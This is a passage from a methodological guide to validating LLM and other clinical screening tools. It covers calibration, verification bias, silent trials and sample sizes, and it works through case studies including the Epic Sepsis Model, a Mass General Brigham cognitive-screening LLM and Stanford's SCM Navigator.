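The people who decide which patients have the condition should not see the tool's score, because it may sway them in doubtful cases. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, also advise determining the outcome in the same way for every patient. A clinic that checks only flagged patients can't know how many cases the tool missed. A clinic needs roughly 200 patients with the condition to measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points. At 5%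 prevalence, that means reviewing about 4,000 charts. It can review fewer if it includes a larger share of the flagged patients than of the others and weights the results, but its estimate of missed cases will then depend on a small sample.

Testing on old records also requires someone who knows how colleagues filled them in. Van Maurik and colleagues point out that "Hypertension: -" in a note can mean that the patient doesn't have it, that nobody asked, or that the question did not apply. They suggest asking a clinician to list patients who should be in the dataset and checking that the software found them. Equipment changes matter too. When one laboratory replaced its analyser, its normal range for a thyroid hormone moved from 7–16 to 11–21, and nothing in a patient's record would explain the jump. A new note template could have a similar effect on a model that reads text.

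### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. Researchers measure it with the AUC, also called the c statistic. No AUC threshold suits every model. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might count as high where strong predictors exist, while 0.6 might be high for an outcome that is harder to predict.

The table shows an invented model that ranks 1,000 patients well but gets their risks wrong.

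| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected cases | Actual cases | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 8 | 1% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 15 | 10% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 86 | 43 | 4.3% |

The model's AUC is 0.85, which many papers would consider good, but every predicted risk is twice the true one. A clinic that meant to assess people with a risk of at least 20% would call in 200 patients, 150 of whom would have a true risk of only 10%. The AUC can't reveal this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every prediction would correct the risks completely but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

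Researchers use three numbers to summarise calibration. The simplest is the ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E), here 43 ÷ 86 = 0.5, where 1 is ideal. The other two come from fitting a line to the log odds, where the log odds of a risk p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

log odds of the actual risk = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out. The calibration intercept, or calibration-in-the-large, is the value of a when b is held at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high overall. In the example, the slope is about 0.78 and the intercept is about −1.2.

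No single measure of calibration is enough. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was 1.01, close to the ideal of 1, but its calibration slope was 0.72 because it overstated the higher risks. A breast cancer model had an acceptable slope of 1.10 but predicted too few recurrences, with an O/E ratio of 1.27. Riley and colleagues recommend plotting a smooth curve of actual against predicted risk over the whole range. The more common plot of ten equal groups would have hidden most of the heart model's error, because nine of the groups had predicted risks below 20%. They reasonably add that the error may do little harm at the higher risks, since doctors would probably treat high-risk and very high-risk patients alike.

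Many LLM tools return only "yes" or "no", so there is no probability to calibrate and the clinic can only count correct and incorrect answers. Developers can ask an LLM for a percentage instead, but they have to check that percentage like any other prediction.

### The Mass General Brigham study of cognitive concerns

In January 2026, Mass General Brigham announced an LLM tool for detecting cognitive concerns, and Jiazi Tian and colleagues published their study of it in *npj Digital Medicine*. The study shows how much results can change between two sets of patients from the same hospital group. The researchers had more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients, whom human reviewers had classified as having or not having cognitive concerns. In an automated workflow, one LLM agent read the notes and gave an answer. Other agents examined its missed cases and false flags, and two more used their suggestions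 to improve the prompt. The cycle repeated until accuracy reached a target or stopped improving. In a second workflow, experts refined the prompt themselves.

The model was small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), the research group's summary, identifies it as Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Fierce Healthcare's news report *Study* also mentions Med42, a Llama-based model with extra medical training.

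The agents tuned the prompt on a set of patients of whom half had concerns, and the team then tested it on other patients, of whom 33% did. In this test, sensitivity fell from 91% to 62%, and specificity was 98%. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) reports the results of both workflows as F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and PPV on a scale from 0 to 1. The automated workflow scored higher than the experts' on the tuning patients (0.93 against 0.87) but lower on the new patients (0.74 against 0.81). One would expect this reversal if the agents had fitted the prompt too closely to the tuning patients.

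CLAI attributes the lower sensitivity to a "prevalence shift", but prevalence alone cannot lower sensitivity, which is calculated only from patients who have the disease. Lower prevalence often accompanies milder disease or shorter records, but in that case the drop is caused by these differences between patients, and the model would still miss the same cases after an adjustment for prevalence.

An earlier version of the study suggests a better explanation, the number of notes per patient. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data*, used the older Llama 3 8B and six agents, and sensitivity fell from 84% in the tuning set to 61% in the other set. Each set had 100 patients, but the tuning set had 2,228 notes and the other had only 1,110. The software counted a patient as positive if the LLM answered "yes" to any one note,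 so patients in the tuning set had on average twice as many chances to be flagged. If every note had the same independent chance of revealing a concern, a tool that missed 16% of patients with 22 notes each would miss 40% of patients with 11 notes each (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), giving a sensitivity of 60%. The close match is partly luck, since notes about the same person are not independent, but a clinic whose patients have short records should take seriously the possibility that the tool will miss more of them.

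The results for the first prompt, "Is this note indicative of any cognitive concern, yes or no?", also show that the two sets differed. Nobody had tuned this prompt on any data, so overfitting can't explain why its specificity was 20% in one set and 56% in the other. Its sensitivity was similar in both sets (94% and 91%), but the sensitivity of the experts' final prompt fell from 87% to 70% and that of the agents' from 84% to 61%. Overfitting probably contributed to those larger falls, but the second set had only 33 affected patients, too few to tell how much.

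When the LLM gave no clear answer, the researchers labelled the patient "uncertain" and left them out of the calculation, which widened the gap further. With the agents' final prompt, this excluded 33 of the 100 tuning patients but only 2 of the others. If a clinic treated the uncertain patients as unflagged, sensitivity would be 74% in the tuning set and 58% in the other set.

The agents' final prompt lists signs of cognitive concern and instructs the model to answer "yes" if any of them applies. Oddly, the list includes preserved independence and the absence of delirium, which describe most healthy people. The model evidently did not follow the prompt literally, because it produced no false positives in either set. The prompt also lists dementia drugs and diagnoses, so some of the patients the model found may already have been under treatment. A clinician should read any automatically written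 prompt before a clinic uses it.

In the published study, an independent expert re-examined 16 patients with concerns whom the LLM had missed, and agreed with the LLM in 7 cases. At 62% sensitivity, 16 missed patients imply about 42 with concerns, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of roughly 47% to 75%. Reclassifying the seven as having no concerns would raise sensitivity to 74%. This correction favours the tool, however, because the expert reviewed only disagreements and so could not find concerns that both the LLM and the first reviewers had overlooked. Fierce Healthcare reports that the human reviewers had the complete record and the LLM had only the notes. The LLM may therefore have missed a patient despite reading the notes correctly, but a screening clinic would still count that as a miss.

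The 33% in the second set is also high for routine screening. In *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment*, Kistler, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reviewed the charts of 525 older adults chosen to represent 59 primary care clinics in North Carolina and found dementia or mild impairment in 8.6%. They tested a search for 114 diagnosis codes and for dementia drugs, without a language model. Its sensitivity was 60% and its specificity 98%, practically the same as the LLM's. The patients and reviewers were different, so the results cannot show which method is better, but they suggest that every test of a note-based tool should include a plain code search on the same patients, to see what reading the notes adds.

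Newer figures from the same hospital group look much better than Tian's, but they describe excerpts from notes rather than patients. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported the accuracy of their two-stage search for memory concerns on 500 excerpts. The small model in the first stage, Med42-v2-8B, had a sensitivity of 98%, but only 65% of the excerpts it selected contained a concern. After GPT-4o checked them, sensitivity was 96% and PPV 94%. The researchers chose the excerpts using the first model's answers and oversampled those it marked positive. Rejected excerpts, which would contain any concerns it missed, were therefore underrepresented compared with real notes, so the 96% sensitivity is probably too high. Finding a concern that a clinician has recorded is also easier than identifying which patients are impaired.

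### What happened with the Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known model to spread ahead of independent testing is one that Epic, the record-system vendor, released in 2018. It uses structured data to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, far below the developer's own results. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

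Epic disputed the findings, and part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise the score of a patient whom a doctor was already treating. Results varied in later tests elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

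In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can train further on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, up from between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. Local tests are still necessary, because the threshold score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

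The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, when the new version is unreliable if no blood count is available. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice. At the University of Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model gave advance warning of about 42% of all cases there. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 still used the old one.

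A second evaluation shows how much the result depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the new version's scores with three standard definitions of sepsis over 198,494 hospital visits. For the same scores and patients, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

The choice of patients mattered just as much. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the whole sample had gone home from the emergency department, and most of those people are easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. The 0.89 therefore doesn't apply to a hospital that wants to screen patients on its wards. Adding healthy 40-year-olds to the test of a memory tool would inflate its AUC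 in the same way.

### Accuracy in different groups of patients

A tool can also work well on average but badly for one group of patients. Repeating the analysis by age, sex, ethnicity, language and type of clinic can reveal this, but AUC alone is not enough for the comparison. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC under the same definition was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. This does not show that the tool serves Black patients better, because AUC does not measure whether a shared threshold catches the same proportion of ill people in both groups. A clinic should therefore compare sensitivity, specificity and the O/E ratio as well.

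The reference standard may be unfair. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of sepsis includes only patients for whom somebody ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the untreated patients count as not having sepsis, and a model that also misses them is scored as correct.

Notes make this harder because clinicians do not write about all patients consistently. Besides the gap between neighbourhoods described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that the odds of a documented memory concern were about five times as high in patients with Parkinson's disease as in similar patients without it. Doctors presumably ask about memory more often when they know a disease can affect it. Patients with obesity or high cholesterol had lower odds of a documented concern. If reviewers set the reference standard from the same notes, neither they nor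 the model can detect a concern that nobody wrote down, and the test counts the patient as correctly unflagged. Finding these patients requires assessing some people directly, whatever their notes contain.

Under the rule in the 2025 study by Tian and colleagues, where one positive note is enough, the LLM will find a smaller share of the cases in a group that visits the clinic half as often, even if it reads every note equally well. It therefore helps to compare the number of notes per patient across groups before attributing a difference to the model. A clinic can also change only the patient's stated sex or ethnicity in copies of a note and check whether the LLM's answer changes without a medical reason.

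Most studies are too small or too uniform to show how accurate a model is for each group of patients. In Tian and colleagues' 2025 study, each set of 100 patients included fewer than ten Black patients. About 95% of the 15,750 people in Wang and colleagues' study were White. When a group contains only a few people with the condition, the model's accuracy for that group is unknown, and a clinic that serves many such patients needs to collect more data before relying on the tool.

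### Repeated runs and reporting checklists

An LLM can give different answers to the same note. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains that an LLM builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. Tian and colleagues set it low, at 0.1, and still received some answers that were neither yes nor no, including strings of random numbers and an instruction to "use the Print Group Designer activity".

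Small error rates add up when a patient has many notes. If an LLM wrongly answers "yes" to one note in a hundred, and one "yes" is enough for a flag, a healthy patient with 22 notes has about a 20% chance of a false flag. If those errors are random, a second run will flag a partly different set of patients. The clinic should run the whole test several times with identical settings and report both the average accuracy and how many patients changed category. It should also include unusable answers in the results, because somebody will have to deal with those patients.

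Checklists help readers judge such studies. TRIPOD+AI lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, including the data source, the patients, the outcome, and discrimination and calibration with confidence intervals. TRIPOD-LLM adapts the list to language models and adds items such as the prompts. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that they often omitted details of the data and prompts, and that few addressed fairness.

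A complete report can still describe a bad test, so reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge the quality of the test. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, it has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the patients, inputs, outcome and analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* lists some of the points reviewers check, including whether each input would be available when the model is used, whether the sample was large enough, and whether information about the outcome leaked into the data.

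## Testing the tool on new patients

A test on past records misses much of what goes wrong in daily use, such as wrong file uploads, unfinished notes and server outages. The next test therefore runs the tool on patients as they arrive, in two stages. In silent testing, the tool scores patients but its results stay hidden from the people treating them. In supervised live use, a small group of clinicians sees the flags, and one of them checks each flag before anyone acts on it. Either stage counts as prospective validation only if the clinic has finalized the tool and the analysis plan before the first patient arrives.

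### What silent testing can catch

A model that performs well on its original data can fail badly on new patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from a Toronto children's hospital that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUC on part of the original data was 0.90. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated their patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the new images and recorded its predictions. On these 523 kidneys the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0% because the model flagged every kidney, so checking only for missed cases would not have revealed the problem.

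The new patients were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, so the team first gave the model the child's age and the side of the kidney, but this hardly helped. The main cause was the file format: the training images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. To check this fix on other patients, the team retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent test on 711 kidneys, which gave an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

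A note-based tool can fail in the same way if, for example, its developers worked with text exported from the record system but the clinic uploads scans. Although a silent trial hides the tool's results from clinicians, somebody still has to check them every few days, or a fault like this one will go unnoticed for months.

A silent test can serve other purposes too. In the NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the tool's output at first, and the team used that period to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends checking subgroups at this stage and trying deliberately difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. For a tool that reads notes, these might include a blank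 page, a letter in another language, and one file with letters about two patients. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) consider the lack of local evidence of performance, equity and safety a major gap in how hospitals adopt AI. A silent test is a fairly inexpensive way to get some of that evidence.

### What to fix, what to measure and when to stop

The table sets out a plan for the clinic with 10,000 patients, assuming it screens about 40 of them each working day and can assess eight flagged patients a day. The limits are examples, and another clinic would choose its own.

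| | Silent testing | Supervised live use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed beforehand | Versions of the model, prompt and software; a provisional threshold; which patients and notes to include; the reference standard; the number of patients | The same versions; the final threshold; which clinicians take part and how they are trained; who checks each flag and how soon; who can switch the tool off |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity and PPV against a blinded assessment | PPV from the assessment of flagged patients, and a continuing blinded check of some unflagged ones |
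| Running of the tool | Failed and incomplete uploads, time from note to score, flags per day | The same, plus flags that nobody opened, reasons for disagreement, and any harm |
| Results that stop the launch | The 95% interval for sensitivity extends below 80%; more than 1% of eligible patients get no valid score; flags average more than eight a day; any score reaches the wrong patient's record | Any score reaches the wrong patient's record; a breakdown goes unnoticed for more than a day; flagged patients wait more than two weeks; a patient comes to serious harm through a missing or wrong result |

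The clinic should write these limits down before it sees any results. After a year's work on a tool, most teams could find a reason to accept a sensitivity of 74%, even if they had originally wanted a higher one.

Failed uploads should be counted in the accuracy figures as well as recorded in the technical log. If 5% of uploads fail and the tool flags 90% of affected patients whose notes do get through, it finds only 85.5% of all affected patients. Late scores need similar treatment, because a score that arrives the day after the appointment may be correct but too late for the clinician to use.

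During silent testing, an assessor may find a serious illness that the patient's own doctor has missed. The assessor then has to tell the doctor. The plan should include a procedure for this, and the analysis should use the tool's result and the assessment as recorded before the doctor was told.

### How many patients the test needs

The number depends mainly on how many patients with the condition the clinic can find. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the usual formula, which is due to Buderer:

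number of patients with the condition = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

The factor 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval, and the margin is the distance from the estimate to either end of that interval. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, the calculation is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, which gives 139 patients with the condition after rounding up. Dividing by the prevalence gives the total number to screen, which at 5% prevalence is 139 ÷ 0.05 = 2,780.

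| Expected sensitivity | Margin | Patients with the condition | Total at 5% prevalence | Total at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 139 | 2,780 | 13,900 |
| 90% | 10 points | 35 | 700 | 3,500 |
| 80% | 5 points | 246 | 4,920 | 24,600 |

Recruiting 2,780 patients at 40 a day takes about 14 weeks. By chance, the sample might include 120 people with the condition or 160, so it is better to end recruitment at a planned number of cases than on a planned date. Estimating specificity requires no extra patients, because almost everyone in the sample is free of the condition. With 139 cases, a tool would have to flag about 121 of them for the whole confidence interval for sensitivity to stay above 80%.

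The silent test of the opioid screener in Wisconsin was far smaller. Afshar and colleagues report a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92% from 100 hospital stays. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 66% to 99%, which is consistent with the screener having found 13 of 14 patients with opioid misuse. The results are similar to those from earlier validation, as the team notes, but the interval is wide enough that the screener could be missing a third of these patients.

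This was also not a silent test in the sense used here. The 100 stays dated from 2021, and the team deliberately included more patients with diagnosis codes for substance use. That is a sensible way to find enough cases, but these patients are probably easier to recognise from their notes than patients with the same problem but no code.

The small sample also left the workload uncertain. The team expected 26 alerts per 1,000 inpatients, based on earlier validation elsewhere, and the addiction service considered that manageable. But the team also expected about 3% of inpatients to misuse opioids. At that prevalence, a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92% would produce about 106 alerts per 1,000, and only 28 of them would be correct. The true number of alerts was probably lower, because the sample included extra patients with other substance problems, who are harder to distinguish from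 patients who misuse opioids. Counting alerts among all new inpatients for a few weeks would have shown the actual rate without any chart review.

To avoid assessing all 2,780 patients properly, the clinic can assess every flagged patient and a random sample of the others, as with old charts. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, the tool would flag about 389 patients, 125 of them correctly, and miss 14. If the clinic assessed the 389 and a random 600 of the remaining 2,391, it might find four missed cases. Each would represent about four missed cases among all the unflagged patients, so the estimated sensitivity would be 125 ÷ (125 + 16), or 89%. This reduces the number of assessments by almost two-thirds, but the interval widens to roughly 75% to 97% because the estimate would change considerably if the sample happened to contain two missed cases or six.

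### A silent test of a sepsis tool

In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) silently tested COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis tool, at two emergency departments in San Diego. They ran it on 754 emergency visits between 1 May and 15 June 2024, including 139 patients with sepsis. The system wrote its results to the record, but the hospital suppressed the alert that nurses would normally have seen.

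An older model, COMPOSER, computes a sepsis score every hour from structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results. If the score is above 0.75, the system raises an alert without using the notes. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, an LLM reads the patient's notes and checks whether they mention each sign on a list, such as fever or low blood pressure. The LLM runs each check three times, and the system keeps the majority answer. A separate formula then ranks 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. The system raises an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the LLM has found a suspicion of bacterial infection. The hospital ran the LLM on its own protected cloud and needed it only about ten times a day.

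| | Past records: COMPOSER alone | Past records: with the LLM | Silent test: COMPOSER alone | Silent test: with the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

For a unit with 20 occupied beds, the silent test's results amount to about four false alarms a day instead of about 16. The results held up on new patients even though many notes were still incomplete when the tool read them, a condition that is hard to reproduce with past records. This is good evidence that reading notes can remove false alarms.

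The absolute figures are less reliable. The test included only patients whose structured score exceeded 0.5 at least once, so it did not count patients with sepsis who never exceeded that score as missed. If there were any such patients, the sensitivity among all patients with sepsis must be lower than the reported figure. The paper does not give their number.

Shashikumar and colleagues also counted an alert as correct if sepsis ranked among the top five conditions for a patient who had it, but as false only if sepsis ranked first for a patient who didn't. The live system raises an alert whenever sepsis is in the top five and bacterial infection is suspected. If sepsis ranked third for a patient without it, the system could therefore raise an alert that the study wouldn't have counted as false. If the researchers applied the rules as written, nurses would see more false alarms than the table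 indicates, and the PPV would be below 58%.

Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false positives and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired. The paper overstates this finding when it concludes that most of these patients would have benefited from the alert. The silent test could not measure benefit because nobody saw the alerts, and a suspicion in the record usually means that a doctor had already thought of infection. The abstract also reports the suspected infections as actual infections.

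### Moving to supervised live use

Once clinicians can see the flags, they may overlook or misread them, or stop examining patients the tool has not flagged. The clinic should therefore start with a few trained clinicians and keep its usual ways of finding patients. Before launch, the Wisconsin team interviewed five clinicians about its alert, then excluded some patients from it and let users decline the recommendation. Five interviews is a small number, but accuracy testing would not have shown the need for these changes.

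*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a study at this stage should report. 151 experts from 18 countries developed the guideline, called DECIDE-AI. It covers small studies in which the tool's output affects real decisions, so it does not cover silent tests. It has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI.

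Several items cover matters that accuracy studies tend to skip. Researchers should state the exact version of the system, how they obtained the input, and how they handled missing or poor data. They should describe the users as well as the patients, including the users' training and whether they used the tool as planned. They should report how often users disagreed with the tool and why. They should explain how they looked for errors and harm, and list what they found. They should report how easy the tool was to use and whether users got better at using it, or state that they did not study this.

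The guideline does not require a comparison group, since a small early study usually can't show whether care has improved, which is a question for later trials. The experts also left out trust and interpretability because there is no accepted way to measure either. They disagreed about changing the system during the study, and the guideline allows it if researchers report each change, its date and its effect. This is reasonable for changes to the screen layout. But if a clinic changes the prompt or the model partway through, it can't pool the accuracy figures from before and after, and it should repeat at least part of the silent test.

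Like TRIPOD+AI, the guideline covers only reporting, and Vasey and colleagues point out themselves that following it does not make a study's methods good.

### SCM Navigator at Stanford

Stanford Health Care has used an LLM-based tool, SCM Navigator, to flag patients from their notes since September 2025. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, describes the tool's first months of use. SCM Navigator looks for surgical patients who would benefit from surgical co-management (SCM), in which a hospital physician looks after the patient's other medical problems alongside the surgeons. The work resembles screening, although the tool selects patients for a service rather than detecting a disease. Physicians previously checked the next day's surgical list by hand and missed some patients.

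The steps run in a fixed order that the LLM cannot change. On the day before surgery, a program collects the anaesthesia team's pre-operative note and the list of current medicines. The LLM, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives them with a prompt containing ten criteria, such as diabetes, heart failure and dementia. Meeting any one of these results in a strong flag, labelled "Affirmative". Four weaker criteria, such as an active cancer, result in a "Maybe", and everyone else is "Negative". The LLM must quote the relevant passage and give the criterion's number. A second call to the LLM puts the answer into a standard format, and the program writes it into the patient's record. Ordinary rules mark a patient as negative if the operation is an outpatient procedure or takes place at another site, or if an outside physician group is responsible for the patient.

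If the second call fails, the result safely defaults to "Maybe", so a physician will look at the case. The tool is less safe when the note lacks information, because the LLM is instructed to answer no and mention that the information may be insufficient.

The researchers developed the tool on 232 past cases. Two physicians and a medical student reviewed the charts together and agreed on the right category for each. o3-mini matched them in 96% of cases and found 91% of eligible patients. All the models tested had a specificity of at least 95%. The physicians who originally triaged these patients had found only 55% of the eligible ones but flagged nobody wrongly. The team also compared the models and reported results on these development cases, so live use was the first test on new ones. The prompt did not change after that.

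### The live results and the counts behind them

By February 2026 the tool had processed 6,193 operations. Physicians saw its category and explanation, and could then record whether they expected to co-manage the patient. Fourteen of the 16 physicians took part and recorded answers for 1,077 cases.

| Tool's category | All cases | Cases with an answer | Physician said yes | Physician said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
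| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 (30%) | 272 | 163 |
| Maybe | 153 | 52 (34%) | 12 | 40 |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 (13%) | 19 | 571 |
| Total | 6,193 | 1,077 (17%) | 303 | 774 |

The study counts both kinds of flag as positive, which gives a sensitivity of 94% (284 of 303), a specificity of 74% (571 of 774) and a PPV of 58% (284 of 487). The results section reports these figures and 203 false positives. The discussion reports 163 false positives, 182 disagreements and a specificity of 78%, but these figures leave out the 40 patients with a "Maybe" flag whom physicians declined. By the study's own definition, the correct figures are 203 false positives, 222 disagreements and a specificity of 74%. The abstract has a similar error. It gives the share of cases flagged as 23%, which counts only strong flags, and the total is 26%.

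Specificity fell from at least 95% in development to 74% in live use, but the flags were judged against different standards. In development, three people applied the criteria to a chart to decide the correct answer. In live use, the correct answer was a single physician's decision whether to take on the patient. If a patient clearly met the criteria but the physician declined, the flag would have counted as correct in development and false in live use. The researchers reviewed 30 flagged patients whom physicians had declined as not complex enough, and found that in 12 cases the physician had overlooked or dismissed a condition that clearly qualified.

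Many of the other false flags were real errors by the tool. Thirty patients were going to a level of care that SCM physicians do not cover, mostly intensive care, and 22 belonged to a surgical service they do not work with. Nobody had put these exclusions into the software. The largest group, 76 patients, met some criterion but seemed too healthy to need the service. The prompt may have contributed, because it lists hypertension as grounds for a strong flag and well-controlled hypertension as grounds for a "Maybe", but allows a "Maybe" only if no strong criterion applies. Taken literally, these rules give everyone with high blood pressure a strong flag.

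The 19 apparent misses have a variety of causes:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The criteria did not cover the patient's problem, such as active substance use | 7 |
| The physician answered yes for a patient of the outside group | 3 |
| The physician probably clicked the wrong answer | 3 |
| The patient developed a complication that was not foreseeable at triage | 2 |
| The anaesthesia note left out important conditions | 2 |
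| The LLM overlooked a condition that was in the note | 2 |

Wang and colleagues stress that the LLM itself was at fault in only two of the 19 apparent misses. This helps a developer decide what to repair, but patients missed because of an incomplete prompt were still missed. If those cases count, 11 of the 19 were failures of the tool. The published prompt has at least one more such gap, since it omits chronic kidney disease, which is in the paper's table of criteria. The researchers estimate that eight of the 19 were not actually misses, although the causes they cite account for only six in their table. Removing those six would raise sensitivity to 96%.

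That correction works in only one direction, because the researchers looked for mistakes among the 19 patients whose negative results the physician had overruled, but not among the 571 on whom the physician and the tool agreed.

### Why 94% is probably too high

Two biases affect the sensitivity, and they need different remedies. One is partial verification, which occurs when only some patients receive the reference standard and the tool's result influences which ones. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that if flagged patients are more likely to be checked and researchers leave out unchecked patients, sensitivity usually comes out too high and specificity too low. At Stanford, physicians gave an answer for about 31% of flagged patients and 13% of the others, so patients the tool missed were underrepresented.

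A standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that the patients with an answer are typical of their category and scales each category up to its full size. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the method. Applied to the Stanford table, it works as follows:

- Of the 1,429 patients with a strong flag, 272 ÷ 435 would be eligible, or about 894.
- Of the 153 with a "Maybe", 12 ÷ 52 would be eligible, or about 35.
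- Of the 4,611 negatives, 19 ÷ 590 would be eligible, or about 148.

Sensitivity is then 929 ÷ 1,077, or 86%, and the same method gives a specificity of 87%. (The number of eligible patients matches the number of answers by coincidence.) The tool would therefore miss about one eligible patient in seven, compared with one in sixteen at the published sensitivity. The specificity is higher than the published one, but it includes all the outpatients and others whom simple rules excluded, who are easy to classify correctly.

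Even the 86% is uncertain. It depends heavily on 19 patients, and random variation in that number alone could put it anywhere from about 80% to 91%. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, warns against relying on such corrections when there are few false negatives. The assumption behind the correction may also be wrong, because physicians might have answered more often when they disagreed with the tool or when the case was simple enough to answer quickly.

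The other bias comes from showing physicians the tool's answer before they gave their own. A physician with 30 patients to triage may well accept a "Negative" without reading the chart, and some physicians in the study did use the tool as a first screen. If a patient's condition is missed by both the tool and the physician, the study counts that patient as a correct negative. Reweighting cannot fix this because the error is in the reference standard.

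The development data suggest that the problem could be large. Without the tool, physicians had found only 55% of eligible patients. (That percentage is approximate, because the accuracy figures published with it imply that 56% of the cases were eligible, while those for the weakest model imply 38%.) It is not known how many of the 571 agreed negatives were in fact eligible; the share could be 5% or 0.5%. If it were 5%, there would be 29 more missed patients. The sensitivity in the table would fall from 94% to 86%, and after the Begg and Greenes correction it would be about 71%.

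A blinded review of a random sample would address both biases. Someone who does not treat the patients draws cases at random from each of the three categories, including cases that no physician answered. Two physicians independently judge whether each patient qualifies, using the chart as it stood on the day before surgery, without seeing the tool's category or the treating physician's decision. A third settles disagreements. The analysis then weights each category by its true size. Random selection ensures that the checked patients are typical of their category, and hiding the tool's answer prevents it from influencing the reviewers, though they can still make mistakes.

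The study collected answers on 590 negatives. A random sample of the same size would have given an estimate of about the same precision without either bias. Reading a chart takes longer than clicking a button, though, and for a condition such as cognitive impairment, the clinic would also have to test some of the sampled patients in person.

The study shows that an LLM can read the notes for a whole surgical list every day, put its answers where physicians will see them, and pick out patients whom physicians overlook. The paper also concludes that the tool triages patients accurately and safely, and that it might eventually do so without a physician. Neither the sensitivity figure nor the report of zero safety events in six months can support those conclusions. The paper does not describe how anyone looked for safety events, which is an item in the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. Before letting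 the tool work alone, Stanford would need to know how many of the 4,611 patients it marked as negative should have been seen.

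## Choosing the referral threshold

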